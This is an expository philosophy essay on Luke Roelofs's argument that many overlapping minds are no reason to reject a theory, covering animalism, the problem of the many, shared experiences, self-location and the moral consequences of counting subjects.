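# Luke Roelofs's "No Such Thing as Too Many Minds" and the too-many-thinkers problem

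## How one human being can come to contain many thinkers

The too-many-thinkers problem is an objection to theories of what we are. According to common sense, each human body contains one conscious subject. A subject, also called a "mind" or "thinker", is anything that has experiences. Many theories imply that there are more: the person and her brain, the person and the animal she sees in the mirror, or trillions of objects that differ by a few particles. Philosophers often treat this result as absurd, and therefore as a reason to reject the theory that implies it. Luke Roelofs disputes that step in *No Such Thing as Too Many Minds*, which the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* published online in 2022 and in print in 2024.

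Suppose you are alone in a room, reading in a chair. Cutter's *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism* presents three ways there could be more than one thinker in that chair. First, you have parts that look capable of experience on their own, such as your brain, your head, or all of your brain except one neuron. Second, there may also be things that share all of your matter but differ from you. A statue and its lump of clay fill the same space, but many philosophers count them as two objects because the lump is older and would survive being squashed, while the statue would not. Barring an afterlife, your body will probably outlast you for a while as a corpse, so by the same reasoning you and your body are two objects. Third, you have no sharp boundary at the scale of atoms. A great many human-shaped objects, each differing from the next by a few atoms at the skin, are equally good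 candidates for being the one reading.

### The thinking animal

The best-known use of the objection is in an argument for animalism, the view that each of us is identical with a human organism. A thought experiment has turned many philosophers against this view, even though it sounds like a truism. Suppose surgeons move your cerebrum into another head. Most people judge that you go with it, since whoever wakes up has your memories and character. But the surgeons have only moved an organ from one animal to another, and the first animal stays behind without its cerebrum. Since you and the animal can be separated, and nothing can be separated from itself, you were never the animal.

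Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, answers with three premises:

1. A human animal is sitting in your chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. You are the only thing in your chair that is thinking.

It follows that you are the animal. If A means "is a human animal", C means "is in your chair", T means "is thinking" and *u* is you, the premises are ∃x(Ax ∧ Cx), ∀x((Ax ∧ Cx) → Tx) and ∀x((Tx ∧ Cx) → x = *u*), and the conclusion is ∃x(Ax ∧ x = *u*). The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks that we are not animals must reject a premise.

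Giving up the first means denying that there are any organisms. Few of Olson's opponents want to do that, since most of them think a person is something an animal constitutes or a stretch of an animal's life. Giving up the second means explaining why a creature with a healthy human brain and a long education cannot think. If it can't, presumably no dog can either. Sydney Shoemaker's explanation, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014), is that a mental state must have its typical effects in the very being whose state it is. Your mental states would have their effects wherever your cerebrum went, so anything that has those states must go there too. An animal would not go with its transplanted cerebrum, so on this view it cannot have those states.

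The remaining option is to deny the third premise and accept that there are two thinkers in the chair, you and an animal, with the same thoughts. Defenders say that for ordinary purposes we count such a pair as one. Olson can therefore sign a copyright form as sole author even if, strictly, his animal also wrote the essay, and his wife does not count as having two husbands. Olson grants that ordinary speech might work like that but still finds the view very hard to believe. He adds that you could never tell which of the two you were, and that the animal, being rational and self-conscious, would meet every ordinary definition of a person. Then either two people share your chair, or being a person has little to do with having a mind like yours.

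Non-animalists can use the third premise too. There is a human head in your chair. It contains a working brain, so it seems to think, and you are the only thinker there. Therefore you are a head. The same argument applies to everything from your waist up, and to your whole body apart from the right leg. You cannot be all of these, since they are not identical with one another, and the thinking-animal argument gives no reason to prefer the animal. Philosophers call this the thinking-parts problem. Peter van Inwagen's metaphysics would solve it. He holds that living organisms are the only composite objects, so strictly there are no heads or other such parts to think. Olson admits that this will satisfy only people who already accept van Inwagen's view.

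An obvious way to get down to a single thinker is to say that the real thinker is the candidate with no superfluous parts. Seemuth Whaley points out in *Too Many Animals, Too Many Thinkers* that this would make animalism false. Arms and legs are superfluous to thinking, so the real thinker would be something closer to a brain than to an animal. This is a problem for animalists because their favourite argument depends on there being a single thinker.

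### Why a part of a thinker should think

The main obstacle to the simpler view that only the whole creature thinks, and not its head or brain, is an argument from duplication. Cutter imagines Brainy, a particle-for-particle duplicate of your brain, kept in a vat in a laboratory on a distant planet and fed the right signals by a computer. Something in that laboratory is conscious. If physicalism is true, experience is nothing over and above the physical, so there is no soul to be the conscious thing, and Brainy is the natural candidate. If consciousness is also intrinsic, whether a thing has it depends only on what that thing is like in itself, so perfect duplicates are either both conscious or both not. Your brain is a perfect duplicate of Brainy, so it is conscious too.

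The argument also applies to less than a whole brain. If Brainy had one neuron fewer and the computer made up for the loss, it would duplicate your brain minus that neuron, which must then be conscious too. There is one such object for every neuron you have. Some philosophers will object that a creature's experience depends partly on its history, such as which colours and shapes its states have tracked. Cutter answers by supposing that Brainy is a brain only recently removed from a suitable body.

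A similar argument covers things that share all their matter. Being a statue partly consists in being the sort of thing that squashing destroys, so a statue and its clay, which would survive squashing, can differ in whether they are statues. Feeling pain doesn't seem to depend on what a thing can survive. How you feel now does not depend on whether you will still exist as a corpse. If physicalism is true and you are a material thing occupying the same space as your body, then you and your body are alike in every present respect that could matter to pain, so when you are in pain, your body is too. This challenges Shoemaker's view that the capacity to think depends on how a thing persists.

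The most direct way to resist the argument is to deny that consciousness is intrinsic. In *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, Sider (2003) calls a property maximal if, roughly, large parts of a thing that has it do not have it themselves. For example, all of a house except one window is not a second house, though the same structure standing alone would be a house. Sider thinks consciousness is maximal too. Your brain and the whole animal both have the intrinsic nature needed for consciousness, which he calls consciousness*. A thing is conscious if it has consciousness* and is not a large part of something else that has it. Your brain therefore isn't conscious while it is part of the animal, but it would be if it were kept alive in a vat. A principle of charity favours this reading because it makes our ordinary statements about how many people are in a room true.

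The drawback is that whether a thing is conscious now depends on its surroundings. Sider was answering Trenton Merricks, who had argued against the view that microscopic facts settle all the others. Merricks's argument relied on consciousness being intrinsic, and in *Maximality and Consciousness* he rejects the idea that whether one is conscious depends on what one is attached to.

Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, draws out some strange consequences of letting a system's consciousness depend on what surrounds it. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, ties consciousness to how much a system's elements causally depend on one another. Under one of its postulates, only the most integrated of several overlapping systems is conscious. Suppose that system is a brain region, T, which contains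 a smaller region, S. S is then not conscious. Now suppose someone builds a copy of S, called S\*, and replaces the rest of T with connections that deliver exactly the same signals at the same times. If no system overlapping S\* is more integrated than it is, S\* is conscious, even though it is physically identical to S. On this theory, a neuroscientist could also end your consciousness by building a more integrated system around your brain, without changing anything that happens inside it, and you could infer from being conscious that no such system surrounds you.

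Tononi defends the restriction as the simpler hypothesis because it implies fewer conscious systems. Blackmon replies that it reduces their number by splitting physically identical things into two kinds, and that theories of this sort should let conscious systems overlap.

Cutter also objects that if your brain is in every internal respect just like something in agony, withholding the word "pain" does nothing to improve its condition. That seems right, and it explains why maximality is much easier to accept for houses. Nobody thinks that a large part of a house misses out on anything when we don't call it a house. Cutter concludes that physicalism is false. A dualist who takes experiences to be something beyond the physical can say that the laws of nature attach them only to the whole animal. The brain in the chair and the brain in the vat would then not be complete duplicates.

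### Clouds, and counting by almost-identity

The largest numbers of thinkers come from the problem of the many, which Peter Unger introduced in 1980. Lewis (1999), in *Many, but almost one*, first published in 1993, illustrates it with a cloud. The cloud seems to have an edge from the ground, but it is a swarm of droplets that thins out gradually. A great many collections of droplets, differing slightly in how much of the fringe they include, are equally good candidates to be the cloud. If all of them are clouds, there are millions in the sky, but if they are all disqualified because none is a better candidate than the others, there are no clouds at all.

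Unger at first concluded that there are no clouds. Other philosophers have tried to show that there is just one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* surveys their attempts. Ned Markosian holds that only one of the collections composes anything, as a brute fact with no further explanation. Supervaluationists argue that the word "cloud" is vague and that each acceptable way of making it precise picks out exactly one candidate, so "there is one cloud" is true although no particular candidate is definitely it. The remaining option, manyism, is that there really are millions of clouds.

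*The Mental Problems of the Many* (Unger 2004) applies the same puzzle to a person sitting in a chair, where there may be many billions of experiencers. Segal's *Materialism and Mental Manyism* sets out the argument in steps. If you are a material thing, some collection of particles composes you. Very many other collections, differing from yours by at most a few particles, also compose objects. You are conscious, and such a small difference cannot make the others unconscious. They are distinct from you and from one another, so there are very many conscious beings where you are.

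Segal doubts that supervaluationism helps at this point, because "conscious" does not seem vague in the way that "tree" or "cloud" is. A woozy person is definitely having an experience, if a fuzzy one. Seemuth Whaley has a different argument for the same conclusion. Kelly-minus is Kelly without one atom of her toe. Put Kelly in an optician's waiting room next to a separate, exact copy of Kelly-minus, and let both complain of blurred vision. Anyone who remarks that both women think they need glasses speaks truly, so no acceptable way of making "thinks" precise can leave out the copy. But then it can hardly leave out Kelly-minus, whom the copy exactly resembles. (This last step again takes duplicates to be alike in thinking, so Sider could refuse it.)

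Besides endorsing the supervaluationist answer, Lewis proposed that in everyday contexts we count by almost-identity rather than strict identity, on which a difference of one droplet makes two things. "There is one cloud" then means that there is a cloud and every cloud is almost identical with it, which is true even if there are millions of clouds. Lewis had made a similar point in an earlier essay about a frail man who asks how many roads he has to cross. If he is crossing where two roads have merged for a stretch, the right answer is "one", even if a map shows two.

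Hud Hudson objects that we also know how to count strictly, and that when we do there still seems to be one cloud. He may be right, but hardly anyone counts clouds strictly outside metaphysics, and intuitions about the result may be weak evidence. A more serious difficulty is that some rival candidates are not almost identical. If it is unclear whether Fred's garage is part of his house, the candidate with the garage and the one without it differ a good deal in size, yet Fred has one house. Lewis also offers a looser standard, on which we count only things that do not overlap. By this standard, you can say that a square with both diagonals drawn contains four triangles, ignoring the four larger ones that are each made of two small ones. Dan López de Sa has argued for relying on this standard.

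The difference matters when we count the thinkers in the chair. Kelly and Kelly-minus are almost identical, but a person and her three-pound brain are not, so they count as one only if we count by overlap.

### What Roelofs claims

Many philosophers are untroubled by the idea that there are, strictly speaking, millions of clouds, but far fewer are as relaxed about millions of minds. Roelofs examines metaphysical, phenomenological and moral arguments for treating many overlapping minds as more problematic than many overlapping physical objects, and concludes that they all fail. On Roelofs's view, then, nobody can reject a theory simply because it implies many minds.

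This claim is conditional and fairly modest. Roelofs does not assert that your brain thinks alongside you, or that there are trillions of you. They write that theories with such implications may or may not be true. Someone could accept the thesis and still believe in exactly one cloud and exactly one mind, for example on supervaluationist grounds. The thesis is not a defence of crowds in general either. A philosopher who finds a million clouds intolerable can still find a million minds intolerable, provided the objection is to the number and not to their being minds. Blackmon goes further than Roelofs, since he thinks that overlapping minds probably do exist in each human brain.

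If the thesis is true, Olson can no longer support his third premise by appealing to the oddity of a second thinker in the chair. He would have to rely on his other objections, chiefly the worry about how you could know which thinker you are. Cutter and Segal would each lose a premise too, because both use the claim that there are not many minds to reject a view about what we are made of.

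## Whether minds can share experiences, and how a thinker knows which one it is

Suppose you have a headache. If your brain also has experiences, then it has a headache too. There may be two headaches, exactly alike, one yours and one your brain's, or there may be a single headache that you both share. Two subjects share an experience only if the same token experience, meaning one particular occurrence, belongs to both. People who drink from the same pot of coffee don't share an experience in this sense, since each has her own taste of it.

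Roelofs argued that minds can share experiences in a doctoral thesis, *Combining Minds* (2015), and in a 2019 book with the same title. If Roelofs is right, having many overlapping minds is less extravagant than it sounds, because they can all share a single experience, such as a headache, instead of each having its own.

Many philosophers think it obvious that nobody else could have your headache. William James called the gaps between different people's thoughts "the most absolute breaches in nature". One argument that experiences can't be shared treats each experience as an instance of a property. On this account, the property, the object that has it, and the time determine which instance it is. You and your brain are different objects, so your headache and your brain's headache must be different too.

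Roelofs (2016), in *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects*, replies that this rule fails for ordinary things with parts. A scratch on the roof of a car is also a scratch on the car, but the car has only one scratch. If conjoined twins share a liver, both metabolise alcohol when the liver does, but there is only one process of metabolising. If your head, your torso and each of your limbs weigh 10 kilograms, you weigh 60 kilograms, not the 120 you would get by adding your weight to that of your parts. Roelofs therefore weakens the rule. Two subjects with no parts in common, such as you and your neighbour, cannot share an experience such as a headache, but two that overlap, such as you and your brain, may be able to.

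Roelofs treats privacy in the same way. On their view, only subjects who have an experience can know it directly, and those subjects must all overlap, whereas a physical fact is open to anyone. Schwitzgebel (2021), in a review of *Combining Minds*, finds it plausible that privacy loses much of its appeal once we consider subjects that share a brain region. This doesn't prove that anyone shares experiences, since headaches might not behave like scratches, but it does mean that an opponent of sharing needs an argument and can't just cite the rule.

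In *No Such Thing as Too Many Minds*, Roelofs adds that an experience's subjects are not intrinsic to it. What a headache is like in itself doesn't settle who has it, or how many do. Roelofs thinks this is consistent with the duplication argument's premise that consciousness is intrinsic, because your experiences can be part of your intrinsic nature even if you are not part of theirs. Similarly, a brick is part of what a wall is like in itself, but nothing about the brick in itself settles whether it belongs to a wall, or whether the wall belongs to a house. This would also explain why you have never noticed your headache's other subjects, since attending to a headache tells you how it feels, and that may not tell you who else has it.

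### Coffee in Naples and Edinburgh

Pierfrancesco Basile argued in 2010 that two subjects with different overall experiences cannot share any part of them. He claims that coffee in Naples never tastes quite the same as coffee in Edinburgh, because everything else you are experiencing affects the taste. This is phenomenal holism, the view that how an experience feels depends partly on the rest of what the subject is experiencing. Basile combines it with phenomenal essentialism, the view that an experience is nothing more than the way it feels, so the same experience cannot feel two different ways.

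A larger subject might taste coffee and smell the sea, while a smaller subject that is part of it has only the taste. For the larger subject, the smell affects the taste. The smaller subject doesn't smell the sea, so its coffee must apparently taste as it would without the smell. The single taste they share would then feel two ways at once, which essentialism rules out.

As Basile recognises, the argument does not apply to subjects who share all their experiences. Many of the cases that first raised the too-many-thinkers problem are of this kind. You and the animal in your chair presumably feel exactly the same things, and so do Kelly and Kelly-minus, who differ by an atom in a toe. The argument applies only to partial sharing, such as between a whole brain and one hemisphere.

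Roelofs thinks that the argument fails there too, even if both of Basile's principles are true. Holism is a claim about which experiences are unified, meaning that they occur together as parts of one experiential whole. The taste is unified with the smell whichever subject we are discussing, so the smell can affect how the coffee tastes to the smaller subject, even though that subject smells nothing. Basile's contradiction requires a different principle, that an experience is affected only by other experiences of the same subject. The observations that support holism concern relations between experiences, and Roelofs sees no reason to accept this further principle about subjects.

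The reply looks logically sound, but it leaves a puzzle about the smaller subject's experience. How could something you don't experience affect how your coffee tastes to you? Roelofs compares this to how we see objects. When you look at a cup, you see only its front, but you see it as the front of something with a back you can't see. Roelofs suggests that a smaller subject would be aware of its own experience in a similar way, as the visible side of something larger. How much it could tell about the hidden side might vary a good deal. In some cases, it might be like glimpsing a movement through a window at night that suggests a huge creature without revealing its shape.

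The suggestion is speculative, and nobody can test it by asking a hemisphere what it experiences. But Basile claimed to find a contradiction, and a coherent description is enough to answer that claim. In *Why Consciousness Can’t Overlap*, Mørch (2025) agrees with Roelofs that minds cannot be kept apart this easily. She calls Basile's argument powerful but doubts the strong form of holism it requires.

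### Can ABC and AB both be subjects?

Mørch's own argument, in a draft dated June 2025, builds on Miller's *Can Subjects Be Proper Parts of Subjects?* (2017) and does not use holism. Miller calls experiences unified if there is something it is like to have them together, and bounded if they are unified with one another and with nothing else. Miller takes it to be essential to a subject that its experiences are both.

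Suppose A is a sight, B a sound and C an itch. If ABC is a subject, its experiences are unified, so A is unified with C. If AB is also a subject, its experiences are bounded, so A is not unified with C. ABC and AB therefore cannot both be subjects. The same reasoning applies to any two supposed subjects who share some experiences but not all.

Miller proposes that experiences are unified only relative to a subject. The sight is unified with the itch for the larger subject but not for the smaller one, which has no itch. This removes the contradiction, so Miller doesn't conclude that overlap is impossible.

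Mørch objects that Miller's solution works only if subjects are something more than their experiences. On the substantive view, which she associates with Descartes, a subject is a distinct entity that has or contains its experiences. She grants that such subjects could overlap. On the bundle view, associated with Hume, a subject is just a set of unified experiences, so there is no separate owner for the unity to be relative to. Miller suspected that his solution was unavailable to anyone who identifies subjects with experiences. Mørch prefers the bundle view because it is more economical. We never find an owner through introspection, and the unity of the experiences already explains why they belong together.

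This appeal to economy is weaker against most people in the too-many-thinkers debate, who think that subjects are animals, brains or other material things. Nobody posits brains to explain the unity of consciousness, and we can find them without introspecting. If brains and animals exist anyway, saying that both have your headache adds no new entities. Mørch could reply that an animal is a subject only in the derivative sense that a bundle of experiences occurs in it, but an animalist has no reason to grant that.

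Roelofs has an answer that also works for bundles. According to Mørch, the 2019 book drops boundedness from the definition of a subject, so any set of unified experiences counts as one. AB is then a subject even though A and B are also unified with C. This makes the number of subjects very large. Your visual experiences make up a subject, and so does your hunger together with one of the sounds you are hearing. Roelofs makes this easier to accept by requiring very little for something to be a subject. Most of these sets are not persons and have no coherent psychology.

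Schwitzgebel describes a reason for counting so many subjects. If two minds were connected bit by bit until they formed one ordinary mind, it would be hard to believe that a single tiny connection turned two subjects into one, and just as hard to say what one and a half subjects would be. On Roelofs's view, there were a great many subjects all along, and the connections only changed how well integrated some of them were.

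Mørch admits that it would beg the question to reject all these subjects as counterintuitive, so she argues from what we can conceive instead. She finds it inconceivable that a set of experiences could be unified and bounded without a subject who has them. But she can easily conceive of her visual experiences, unified as they are, without a subject who has only those. She infers that unity guarantees a subject only when combined with boundedness, and concludes that the definition with both conditions is right.

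Mørch's conclusion is stronger than her comparison supports. Even if unity and boundedness together are sufficient for a subject, it doesn't follow that boundedness is necessary, and she says she sees no clear contradiction in supposing that her visual experiences have a subject of their own. She has given a reason to doubt that every unified set is a subject, which is a real problem for the permissive account, but she hasn't shown that subjects can't overlap. Roelofs shows how overlap could be consistent but gives little reason to think that your hunger and a passing sound have a subject of their own. *No Such Thing as Too Many Minds* needs only consistency. Any positive reason to believe in the extra minds has to come from elsewhere, such as the duplication argument.

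### Which thinker are you?

Olson's worry about self-knowledge would remain even if everyone agreed that minds can share experiences. Suppose you are a person and the animal in your chair is not. You both think "I am a person" on exactly the same evidence, but only you are right. How do you know that you aren't the one making the mistake? With two candidates, it seems you should be only about half confident that you are the person.

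Roelofs deals with this in a note, saying that they endorse Sutton's replies in *The Supervenience Solution to the Too-Many-Thinkers Problem* and have little to add. Sutton first argues that two thinkers need not do twice as much thinking. One thing supervenes on another if it can't change unless the other does, as the calories in a drink supervene on its ingredients. If thinking supervenes on the parts of a brain and their arrangement, then making that brain part of a larger object, without changing anything inside it, can't double the amount of thinking. So the person and the animal share one mental life, which shouldn't be counted twice, just as your arm's nine pounds are already included in your body's 150.

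Sutton then argues that "I" is ambiguous. If you say that you never kicked in the womb when noisy trains went by, you mean the animal. If you say that you would wake up in another body after a cerebrum transplant, you mean the person. When you say that you enjoy chocolate, you could mean both. In a discussion of what persons are, "I am a person" refers to the person even when the animal thinks it, so the animal isn't mistaken. Philosophers usually hold that nobody can use "I" and pick out the wrong thing, but this account requires Sutton to give up that guarantee for thinkers who share their thoughts.

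Even if the two thinkers feel the same from the inside, you may still be able to know that you are a person. Sutton compares this to driving on a stretch of road where two highways have merged. You can't tell highway A from highway B there, but you know that you are on both, and therefore that you are on A. Similarly, if you know that these thoughts belong to both a person and an animal, you know that they belong to a person.

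The comparison is imperfect. A driver can be on two roads without being either of them, but Olson is asking which thing you are, and you can't be identical with two things. Sutton thinks the question rests on a false assumption that the thoughts have just one owner. That is a good reply if the thoughts are shared, because then there is only one thought "I am a person" to assess, with no false counterpart in the animal. If each thinker had its own matching thought, Olson's question would be much harder to dismiss. Sutton's answer about self-knowledge therefore depends on the defence of sharing.

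### The whale

Builes and Hare, in *Why Aren't I Part of a Whale?*, raise a different problem about self-knowledge, which depends on how many thinkers there are in different places. They consider three claims together: any collection of material things composes a further thing, people consist of finitely many smallest parts, and whether a thing is conscious depends only on its intrinsic properties (leaving aside what it could do or survive). Together these imply that there are an enormous number of conscious beings wherever there is a person, and that the number rises steeply with size. Something made of *n* smallest parts has 2ⁿ − 1 parts, so each additional smallest part roughly doubles the total. One of the two authors, "Heavy", is about 20 kilograms heavier than the other, "Light", and so has some 2 × 10²⁷ more atoms. Heavy therefore has at least 2 to the power of 2 × 10²⁷ times as many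 parts. Not all of them are conscious, but Heavy must contain vastly more conscious beings than Light.

To see why this matters, suppose you wake up in one of two prisons, East or West. Either they hold equal numbers of prisoners or West holds 99 times as many as East, and you think these two possibilities are equally likely. Then you learn that you are in East. Your chance of being there was 1 in 2 if the split is even, but only 1 in 100 if it is lopsided. Your confidence in the lopsided split should therefore fall from 1/2 to 1/51.

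The same reasoning applies to the three claims. Let P be your initial confidence in them, and suppose that Heavy contains M times as many conscious beings as Light. On learning that you are in Light's vicinity, your confidence should become

2P / (2P + (1 − P)(M + 1)),

which is practically zero when M is so large. Heavy does better for a moment, rising from 1/2 to about 2/3. But Heavy is much lighter than the heaviest human being, who is in turn tiny beside the largest whale. If the three claims are true, almost all the conscious beings on Earth are parts of that whale. You are not, so you should be nearly certain that at least one of the claims is false.

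This challenges Roelofs more seriously than the complaint that many minds are absurd, because it has no counterpart for clouds. You can't find out that you are one cloud and not another. If the argument works, a huge number of minds can be evidence against a theory in a way that a huge number of clouds is not, which Roelofs denies.

But Builes and Hare don't regard it as a refutation, and each rejects one of the principles behind the prison calculation. Light denies that learning where or who you are should change your confidence about what the world as a whole is like. That would block the argument completely. It would also mean that learning which prison you are in gives you no evidence about how the prisoners are divided, which many people will find hard to accept.

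Heavy keeps the prison reasoning but denies that you should spread your confidence evenly over conscious beings. Heavy argues that asking who you are means asking which being is aware of exactly these things. If the three claims are true, all the conscious parts of Heavy are aware of the same things, so no single being is the answer. The sensible question is which group is aware of them, and there are only two groups, one for Heavy and one for Light. Each group gets half your confidence, however many members it has. This fits well with Sutton's reply to Olson, since Heavy and Sutton both deny that you must be one particular thinker.

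However, Heavy's answer works only for thinkers who are all aware of the same things, and the subjects in Roelofs's permissive account are not. If every set of unified experiences is a subject, a field of *n* experiences contains 2ⁿ − 1 subjects, each aware of something different, and every extra experience roughly doubles the number. Most subjects would then be fragments of whichever creature has the richest experience, and you could ask again why you are not one of them. Someone who accepts that account would probably need Light's answer instead.

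## Whether many minds in one body would upset ordinary morality

Unlike the number of clouds in the sky, to which we owe nothing, the number of minds in a body matters morally, because minds can suffer and it usually matters how many sufferers an action would help. If larger bodies contain vastly more thinkers, as they do in the whale argument, then larger people may have a far stronger claim on our help. Cutter and Segal both rely on moral results like this one to reject the idea that each of us contains many minds.

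### The larger patient

Jonathan Simon raised the objection in 2017, using a principle called Hedonic Beneficence. In Cutter's version, if two options would relieve each affected experiencer's pain equally, then other things equal you ought to choose the one that helps more experiencers. This seems about as safe as any moral principle. If one dose of painkiller could help either one patient or two, you should help two.

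Here is an invented example of what happens when we add manyism about minds. Small and Large are in equally severe pain, and a doctor can treat only one of them. Small has 20 particles at the edge of his body that we could count either as parts of him or as parts of his surroundings. Each can be included or excluded independently, so there are 2²⁰ candidates for being Small, or about 1.05 million. Large has 30 such particles, so there are 2³⁰ candidates for being Large, or about 1.07 billion. If every candidate is conscious and in pain, and we count them by strict identity, treating Large helps 1,024 times as many sufferers as treating Small. The doctor should then treat Large even over a thousand patients like Small.

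Real bodies have far more than 30 doubtful particles. Cutter mentions skin cells that are about to fall off, loose hairs, and countless atoms entering or leaving through breathing and digestion. Since many of these particles are at the surface, Segal concludes that when two people need a kidney and everything else is equal, manyism implies that we should give it to the one with the greater surface area.

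Cutter has a good argument that a manyist can't say only one of the candidates matters morally. He holds that a huge difference in value can't rest on a minuscule difference in the underlying facts. If one candidate's agony is very bad, then the state of a candidate who differs by a single atom must be at least somewhat bad. So if manyism is true, the near-duplicates matter too, and we have to decide how to count them.

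### Which standard of counting does morality use?

Roelofs replies that Hedonic Beneficence is true only if we count by almost-identity, as Lewis did with clouds. All the candidates for being Small overlap almost completely, so they count as one, and so do the candidates for being Large. The doctor can then help only one sufferer either way, so the principle gives no reason to prefer Small or Large.

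Roelofs has a reason for thinking that this changes nothing in ordinary morality, though it could look like a convenient adjustment to save a theory. We never chose between the two standards in everyday moral thinking because we assumed that they always gave the same answer. When people learned to help two rather than one, the two were separate people in separate bodies. The principle they learned fits those cases equally well whether "more" means more by strict identity or more by almost-identity. Simon's objection needs the strict version, but ordinary cases don't support that version over the other.

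In his 2025 paper, Segal says he doesn't understand why we should count by almost-identity when working out which action does the most good. He finds strict counting overwhelmingly plausible once someone raises the question, but he never claimed to have learned it from everyday morality.

This has some force. If a being is in agony, it seems odd that its claim to relief should shrink because another being in agony shares most of its parts. A doctor who treated identical twins as one patient because they were so alike would be making an awful mistake. But twins are separate organisms that only resemble each other, while almost-identical beings share most of their parts. Small's million candidates share a brain and whatever happens in it when he is in pain, so it is much less obvious that a doctor who counts them as one has left anybody out.

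Cutter's principle about small differences also gives manyists a reason for the looser standard, although he doesn't use it this way. Suppose that ten flakes of skin come loose on Small's arm, so that he now has 30 doubtful parts instead of 20. By strict counting, his bed now holds 1,024 times as many sufferers, and ten flakes of skin have made his pain a vastly greater evil. Someone who accepts both manyism and Cutter's principle should therefore doubt that strict counting measures how bad Small's pain is. Cutter would answer that manyism is the problem and that we should give it up. But Segal asked why anyone should count by almost-identity, and this reason doesn't depend on wanting manyism to be harmless.

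Segal and Roelofs disagree about which of three claims to reject. Manyism, Hedonic Beneficence and strict counting together imply that the larger patient should come first, which both think is wrong. Segal is so sure of strict counting that he rejects manyism, and with it materialism about human beings. Roelofs rejects strict counting. I suspect that few people who became convinced of manyism on independent grounds would start giving kidneys to larger patients first. Most would probably conclude that they had been counting the wrong things, which suggests that strict counting isn't as firmly rooted in our moral thinking as Segal believes.

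### A person and her brain

Almost-identity doesn't help if you and your brain are both conscious, because most of your matter is outside your brain. Another invented patient, Cutter's Brainy, is a brain kept alive in a vat, in just as much pain as an ordinary patient in the next room. If we count by almost-identity, the ordinary patient is two sufferers, a person and a brain, while Brainy is one. Hedonic Beneficence would then favour the patient with a body, which seems unfair to Brainy.

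Many things are also intermediate in size between you and your brain, such as all of you except a finger, or all of you except both arms. They can be arranged in a series where each differs only slightly from the next but the first and last are very different. Counting by almost-identity gives no clear number of subjects in such a series.

For cases like these, Roelofs adds functional almost-identity, by which things can count as one because they overlap in function, even if they share little of their matter. You think with your brain, and your brain, if it thinks at all, thinks through the same activity. Your arms add a lot of matter but no further thinking. By this standard, you, your brain and everything in between count as one sufferer, and so does Brainy.

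Counting by simple overlap would give the same result here, but it would also count conjoined twins who share only a liver as one person. The functional standard avoids this because a liver plays no part in thinking.

The functional standard helps less when one subject does only part of what another does. Crummett (2022), in *What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?*, argues that typical adults may well contain "non-agential subjects", which would have morally significant experiences but would not be responsible for some or all of what the organism voluntarily does. If a convicted thief contains such a subject, sending the thief to prison may also lock up someone who stole nothing. That subject would be hard to dismiss as the thief counted twice, because the two differ in a way that matters to punishment. Roelofs's standards of counting deal with near-duplicates, and they don't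 show that every extra mind is morally harmless.

### When enough people are affected

Cutter argues that what we ought to do could change even if every body contained exactly two thinkers. The doubling would make no difference only if morality were just a matter of adding up benefits. A choice between helping one and helping two would then become a choice between helping two and helping four, and the second option would still be better. But most people also accept constraints, which forbid some actions that would have the best results, and prerogatives, which allow us to refuse some sacrifices even when making them would be best. Both tend to be overridden when the stakes are high enough. Perhaps you may break a promise for a vastly better outcome, though not for a marginally better one, and perhaps you must submit to torture to spare a million other people, though not to spare two. Doubling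 the number of subjects could raise the stakes enough to override a constraint or prerogative.

For example, suppose you may break a certain promise only if doing so would spare at least 1,000 subjects from agony. With 600 patients at risk, you must keep the promise if each patient contains one subject, but you may break it if each contains two, because 1,200 subjects are then at risk.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because the threshold of 1,000 subjects comes from our judgements about cases like this one, where we consider 600 patients, or 1,000, and decide whether that is enough. If every patient turns out to contain two subjects, we can keep those judgements and say that the threshold was always 2,000 subjects. Cutter could insist that twice as many sufferers make the situation worse than we thought. But then he is assuming strict counting again, and the threshold argument gives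 no new support for it.

Adjusting the thresholds can't solve everything, however. It does nothing for Small and Large, whose numbers rise by different amounts. It also does nothing for rules that distinguish yourself from others. You may risk your own neck for fun, but not other people's. Segal argues that if manyism is true, a bungee jump is as morally serious as it would be if millions of others would share your thrill and would also die if the cord broke. Donating a kidney would carry a similar burden, since millions of others would share the discomfort and the danger. (He grants that a successful donation would also save millions, but doesn't think this makes the result any more believable.)

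Roelofs's approach suggests that "others" in such rules should mean people who aren't almost identical with you. This is easier to accept if gambling with other people's lives is wrong largely because they haven't agreed to it. Your near-duplicates have had every thought about the jump that you have had, and they have all decided to jump.

### Haircuts and personites

Some of the candidates in a barber's chair include hair that the barber is about to cut off. Merricks objects that if these candidates can't survive losing it, a haircut destroys a great many conscious beings. A manyist could reply that they survive and merely get smaller. Even if they are destroyed, counting by almost-identity gives one person before the haircut and one afterwards, with the same memories and plans, so nobody's conscious life has been cut short in the way that makes death bad.

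Mark Johnston's personite problem is harder. It arises for four-dimensionalism, the view that people are spread out in time much as roads are spread out in space, so that your childhood is a part of you. In *The Personite Problem and the Stage-Theoretic Reply*, Noonan describes personites as shorter-lived, person-like things that extend across part of a person's life. One might begin at your birth and end next Tuesday. Cutter points out that many personites are intrinsic duplicates of possible people whose whole lives are that short. It is therefore hard to deny that these personites matter morally if you do.

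Johnston's example is learning a difficult language before going abroad. You put up with months of drudgery and enjoy the benefits later, but some personites end before the trip, so they do the work and get nothing for it. Punishment is also a problem, because it falls on personites who didn't exist when the crime took place. Cutter thinks results like these are strong evidence against four-dimensionalism.

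Almost-identity can't remove this problem. Small's candidates all feel the same pain and benefit from the same painkiller, so how we count them makes little difference to any of them. But a personite that ends before the trip and one that goes abroad have conflicting interests, and their lengths may differ by decades.

*Johnston's Puzzle about Personites*, a comment on an early draft of Johnston's work, proposes changing what counts as a distinct individual in ethics. Four-dimensionalists could treat two personites as the same individual for moral purposes if they belong to the same person, even though they are not strictly identical. Burdening one for the sake of the other would then be ordinary prudence. Johnston replies that this is still unfairly biased against the personites. The objection is understandable, since the personite that ends on Tuesday never gets to speak French.

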